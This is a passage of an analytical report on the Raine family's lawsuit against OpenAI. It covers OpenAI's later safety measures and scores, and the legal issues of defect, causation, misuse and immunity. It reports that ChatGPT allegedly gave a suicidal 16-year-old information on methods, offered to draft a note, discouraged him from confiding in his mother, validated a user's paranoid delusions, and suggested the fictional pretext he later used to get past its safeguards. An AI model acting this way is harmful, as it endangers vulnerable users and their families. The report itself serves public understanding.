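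OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT, and began doing so widely in January 2026. Users it judges to be under 18 get stricter settings. This partly addresses the Raines' complaint that OpenAI did not check ages, although an estimate is weaker than verification. It is less clear that age estimation would have helped Adam, because his parents allege that ChatGPT's memory already recorded that he was 16, and knowing his age would have mattered only if OpenAI had treated him differently because of it.

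In October 2025 OpenAI appointed an eight-member council on well-being and AI. The Raines objected that no member was an expert in suicide prevention. A separate and much larger group of clinicians advised on ChatGPT's replies, and their work is easier to assess because OpenAI published results.

On 27 October OpenAI reported that it was moving sensitive chats from other models to safer ones, and that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, based on clinicians' judgments of 630 responses. In an automated test, the update met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the version of GPT-5 released in August. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It chose hard cases, so the failure rates do not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI wrote the standards itself,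 and its clinicians often disagreed about what a good answer was.

The measured gains also vary between test runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* shows the October update raising the score for avoiding self-harm instructions from 80.5% to 89%, and the score for handling suicidal intent from 87.4% to 93.3%. When OpenAI reported on the same two versions in its *GPT-5.1 System Card*, the first score again rose by 8.5 points, but the second was 89.3% for both versions. The improvement on instructions therefore seems reliable, while the one on intent may not be. Among later models, the self-harm score in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card rises from 83.6% for GPT-5.1 to 93.6% for GPT-5.2, then falls to 87.8% for GPT-5.5. These scores exclude safeguards outside the model, such as the classifier.

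Outside research supports the claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o, but from a low base. Peart and colleagues cite simulations by Wei and colleagues in which users gave culturally specific hints of suicide risk. GPT-4o mentioned the risk in 8.3% of its responses, and GPT-5 did so in 41.7%.

The Raines objected that GPT-4o remained available, including to minors. A post by Altman on 14 October 2025 also alarmed them. He said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions, and he promised a version of ChatGPT that would behave more like "what people liked about 4o". OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, citing low use rather than safety.

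On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative as a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that person may get a notification if automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. Of all the changes, this comes closest to addressing the exchange about Adam's room. But it is optional and only for adults, and OpenAI relies on the alerts to parents for teenagers.

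The same month, OpenAI gave ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier conversations, so that a warning sign in one chat could affect its answers in another. OpenAI's *ChatGPT recognize context in sensitive conversations* reports a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI has also made its mental health tests more realistic. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card, the newer tests use simulated users and check every reply in a conversation, while the standard ones check only the last. The newer tests are better suited to what the Raines allege, because a dangerous answer in the middle of a chat counts as a failure even if the final message gives a helpline number.

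### Congress, California and the Federal Trade Commission

The case had its clearest political influence in the US Senate. Matthew Raine testified before a Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025, three weeks after filing suit, alongside other parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children. OpenAI announced its plan for age prediction the same day. The timing suggests that the hearing affected when OpenAI made the announcement, but the company had already promised stronger protections for teenagers in August.

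California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has a weaker connection to the Raines. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam died, so the case cannot have prompted it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, after the suit had drawn wide attention, which may have helped it pass. The law requires companies to have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to crisis services. The Raines want companies to end such conversations, but the law does not require this. Peart and colleagues point out that the law covers only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and so misses distress that emerges indirectly.

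The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children on 11 September 2025. It ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested for and limited harm. The lawsuit, filed 16 days earlier, may have helped prompt the inquiry, but since the inquiry covered seven companies, it probably had other causes too.

In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began that summer. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents and safeguards. No public evidence ties the subpoenas to the Raine case in particular, and Anthropic is not a defendant in it.

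## Whether OpenAI is legally responsible: defect, causation, misuse and immunity

The Raines' case against OpenAI rests on four premises:

1. ChatGPT is a product, so the law of defective products applies to it.
2. GPT-4o's design was defective.
3. OpenAI failed to warn families of the dangers.
4. The design, or the lack of warnings, was a substantial factor in Adam's death.

The parents do not need to prove all four premises. Only the strict-liability claims require ChatGPT to be a product, and either a defect or a missing warning would be enough. But the parents must prove causation to recover damages for the death. OpenAI denies responsibility and raises defences that could defeat or reduce the claims even if the premises are true. No merits ruling in the ChatGPT cases is publicly known, so the best guide is how courts have treated comparable claims.

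### Whether ChatGPT is a product

California imposes strict liability on the makers of products but not on people who provide services. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines call ChatGPT a mass-market product "and/or product-like software", a hedge that suggests they expect OpenAI to dispute that it is a product. They argue that OpenAI designs one model and sells it to the public like any other mass-market good. OpenAI can reply that its customers pay for access to a service and receive text from it.

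Courts have been reluctant to treat text as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court applying California law ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product, though it suggested that software might be. ChatGPT is software that produces text, so whether it counts as a product may depend on which part of it the Raines blame. Its memory feature looks like software design, while a sentence it wrote about Adam's brother looks more like the contents of a book.

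The nearest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let her design-defect and failure-to-warn claims proceed. Accounts differ on whether Conway decided that the chatbot is a product. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) treats the question as settled, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes it as still open.

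Both have a point. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. But she was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before anyone had tested the facts. A ruling by a federal trial judge in Florida also does not bind a state judge in San Francisco.

A California ruling points the other way. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), a coordinated proceeding over harm to young users of social media, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court dismissed the product liability claims but let the plaintiffs pursue negligence, as she recounts in *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024). A month after the 2023 decision, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers instead examined the apps feature by feature in the parallel federal litigation and allowed some product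 claims.

If Schulman followed Kuhl, the Raines would lose their two strict-liability claims and keep the rest. They would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, which they already allege, and they would lose some useful rules of evidence. In California, plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, but since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) they have been able to use them to prove a defect under strict liability. The changes OpenAI made after the lawsuit could therefore be much more important as evidence if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

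### Whether the design was defective

California's two tests for a design defect come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and a plaintiff has to satisfy only one.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The Raines say no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give him information about suicide methods. If the quoted exchanges are accurate, this is a strong argument, and jurors need no expert to follow it. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Few jurors know from everyday experience how much a language model should agree with its users, so the test suits the claim about suicide methods much better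 than the claim about sycophancy.

The other test weighs risks against benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This helps the Raines because OpenAI holds most of the evidence.

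The Raines propose automatic refusal as a safer design, which they say OpenAI already used for copyright. When a user asks for the full text of a book, ChatGPT declines. The Raines say that it also stops the conversation, but their examples don't show this. They quote a reply to Adam in which ChatGPT refused to make an image that broke its content policy, then offered to help with something else. The comparison shows that OpenAI could train a model to refuse a request, but not that it had a working way to end conversations.

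OpenAI could add that a request for a whole book is easier to recognise than a disguised question about suicide. But many of Adam's messages were not disguised, and OpenAI's own rules barred ChatGPT from answering questions about suicide methods, so the company would struggle to argue that refusing such questions would have deprived users of something valuable. A stronger argument would be that no design available at the time could have made refusals reliable.

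The Raines' argument that ChatGPT should have ended conversations is weaker, because clinicians disagree about whether that is safer. In their amended complaint, the Raines also give two different dates, May 2024 and February 2025, for when OpenAI dropped the rule requiring refusal. They need a clear date to argue that OpenAI gave up a safer design it had already used.

### Whether OpenAI failed to warn

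Under strict liability, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were known or knowable from the science of the time. The Raines say OpenAI should have warned about psychological dependency, harmful content, the limits of its safeguards and the particular risks to minors.

The Raines' evidence of what OpenAI knew is uneven. They quote Altman as admitting that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach" and that "we haven't figured that out yet". He said this on a podcast in July 2025, three months after Adam died, and was referring to whether chats should have the legal confidentiality of a session with a therapist. The remark is poor evidence that he knew of a danger while Adam was alive. OpenAI's statement that safeguards can degrade in long conversations is better evidence, but the company said only that it had learned this "over time", so the Raines need internal records that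 show when it found out.

OpenAI points to an FAQ page that tells users not to rely on ChatGPT's output without checking it, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. That warning is about accuracy, and someone who checked every fact ChatGPT gave them could still come to depend on it.

The parents also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. They say it would have let them prevent or monitor Adam's use. This is plausible for a prominent warning aimed at parents, and less so for one that only Adam would have seen.

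### Whether ChatGPT caused the death

A substantial factor is one that contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It does not have to be the only cause, but conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI said a full reading of the chats shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, the company relied on Adam's statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. It also said ChatGPT had referred him to help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) quotes a passage in which OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also says he found information about suicide elsewhere.

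The parents can hardly dispute that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, because they quote him telling it that he had had them since he was about 11. But the law does not excuse a defendant just because a healthier person would have survived. The question is whether Adam would have died when he did without ChatGPT. Other sources of information make it less likely that ChatGPT's answers about methods were decisive, but they do not account for its advice against confiding in his mother.

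The referrals help both sides. They show that ChatGPT often did what OpenAI intended, and the Raines concede that it responded to Adam's most explicit messages with "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". But the referrals also suggest that the system repeatedly detected a risk, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have foreseen his death.

If people did ignore Adam's cries for help, that could be another cause of his death, but under California law a death can have several causes. The only evidence OpenAI has publicly described that people ignored him is what Adam, a distressed teenager, told ChatGPT.

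Courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. The leading California case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family alleged that the defendants' threats and accusations drove a man to kill himself. The appeal court said that a defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. A negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse, and not if the person understood the act and could have refrained from it.

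The *Tate* rule is probably the most serious obstacle to the Raines' negligence claims. They do not allege that OpenAI meant to distress Adam, and the weeks of planning they describe do not look much like an uncontrollable impulse. Their best reply is that OpenAI's safeguards existed to prevent suicide, so his suicide cannot count as an unforeseeable intervening cause. They can add that *Tate* predates strict product liability in California, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to their strict liability claims.

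OpenAI can also cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a 24-year-old who died by suicide sued the church whose pastors had been counselling him. The California Supreme Court ruled that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. It limited the duty to prevent a suicide to special relationships, such as a hospital's with its patient, and worried that a wider duty would discourage people from offering counselling. OpenAI could make a similar argument about chatbots that talk to people in distress.

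But *Nally* was about a failure to help. The Raines allege that ChatGPT did harm by giving Adam dangerous information and discouraging him from letting his family step in. The more of that they can prove, the less *Nally* matters. If they can prove only that ChatGPT should have tried harder to get him help, *Nally* could defeat their case.

The suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother would extend the causation question, because her executor has to link ChatGPT to her death through another person's crime. Soelberg's own estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Judge Seeborg refused to pause that suit, listed in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), but did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either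 death.

In a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument would be harder to make about Adam, who allegedly told ChatGPT what he planned.

### Misuse and the terms of use

As a fallback, OpenAI argues that any harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that the company cited its rule that users under 18 need a parent's consent. OpenAI also cited its bans on using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and on bypassing its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

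In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms therefore hurt its case, because forbidding a use shows that the company foresaw it. The terms also may not bind Adam's family as a contract, since California lets minors, or their heirs if they die, cancel most contracts.

OpenAI also says Adam got around its safeguards by giving false reasons for his questions. The original *Complaint* says he did so at least once. But ChatGPT had already suggested that he might be asking because he was writing something, and his parents say this taught him what to claim. In their last exchange, he allegedly gave no pretext, and ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking". The misuse defence is therefore unlikely to defeat the whole case. It could still reduce the damages, because California jurors can assign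 a share of the fault to the person who died. They would, however, judge a 16-year-old by what is reasonable at that age.

A newer California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It took effect in January 2026, after Adam's death, and may not apply to his case because California courts presume that new laws are not retroactive. Even if it did apply, it might not change much, because defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability and point to the fault of others, the defences OpenAI has raised.

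### The dispute over context

Each side says the other has given a misleading picture of the chats, and the public cannot check. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint contained "selective portions" that needed more context, and that it had filed the transcripts under seal. In a 17 December update, it said the Raines wanted only part of them kept sealed and that the court would decide.

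OpenAI's charge of selective quotation has some support. The original complaint ends its quotation of ChatGPT's last reply with an ellipsis, just after a passage telling Adam that his wish to die did not come from weakness. The amended complaint quotes more of the reply, including the words "Let's just talk" and a question about what he was feeling then. Readers of the original would not know that ChatGPT had made a weak attempt to delay him. The Raines now present those words as proof that ChatGPT was built to keep him engaged. The words could support either reading, and the longer quotation still has gaps.

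The Raines also give two dates for ChatGPT's offer to draft a suicide note. Near the start of the original complaint, they say it came five days before Adam's death. Later, they say it came in the early hours of 10 April, the day before he died. The amended complaint repeats the discrepancy. It is probably a drafting error, and time stamps should settle it.

It's hard to imagine what context would justify ChatGPT giving Adam information about suicide methods, though more context might show that it urged him many times to get help.

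### Section 230

OpenAI also invokes Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content provided by others. For instance, a social network is usually not liable for what its users post. But the law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of that content, and ChatGPT generates its replies itself.

Jess Miers, a lawyer then at the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in 2023 that the law should still cover chatbots, because they respond to users' prompts and draw on text written by others. The law professor Eugene Volokh argued the opposite in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), reasoning that the software composes the sentences itself. Volokh's argument fits the statute better, because nobody else wrote the reply in which ChatGPT told Adam not to leave something where his family might find it.

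The Raines can also argue that Section 230 does not bar their claims because they are suing over ChatGPT's design rather than any particular text. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed crash. Kuhl has also repeatedly rejected the Section 230 defence in the social media cases. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that she did so again in November 2025 and sent three of the cases to trial. Section 230 therefore looks like one of OpenAI's weaker defences.

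### The First Amendment

The Raines' best answer to a Section 230 defense is that ChatGPT's words are OpenAI's own creation. But that argument also makes the words look more like OpenAI's speech, which the First Amendment may protect.

Character Technologies raised a free speech defense in *Garcia*, and Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects such output, partly because people have a right to receive information. Peter Salib disagrees in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that nobody at the company means to communicate what the model writes.

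OpenAI could still lose even if the output is speech. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeal court threw out a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne. The judges noted that the singer had not been interacting with any particular listener. But ChatGPT was replying to one teenager, and it allegedly had months of information about him. In that respect, the Raines' case is closer to *Weirum v. RKO* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a live contest that led teenage drivers to race each other, killing a motorist.

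In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which concerned a man who had urged strangers online to end their lives, Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, including by words. If California judges took the same approach, ChatGPT's information about methods would have little protection as speech, while its validating replies would have much more. The sycophancy at the centre of the Raines' theory could therefore be the hardest part of ChatGPT's behaviour to hold OpenAI liable for.
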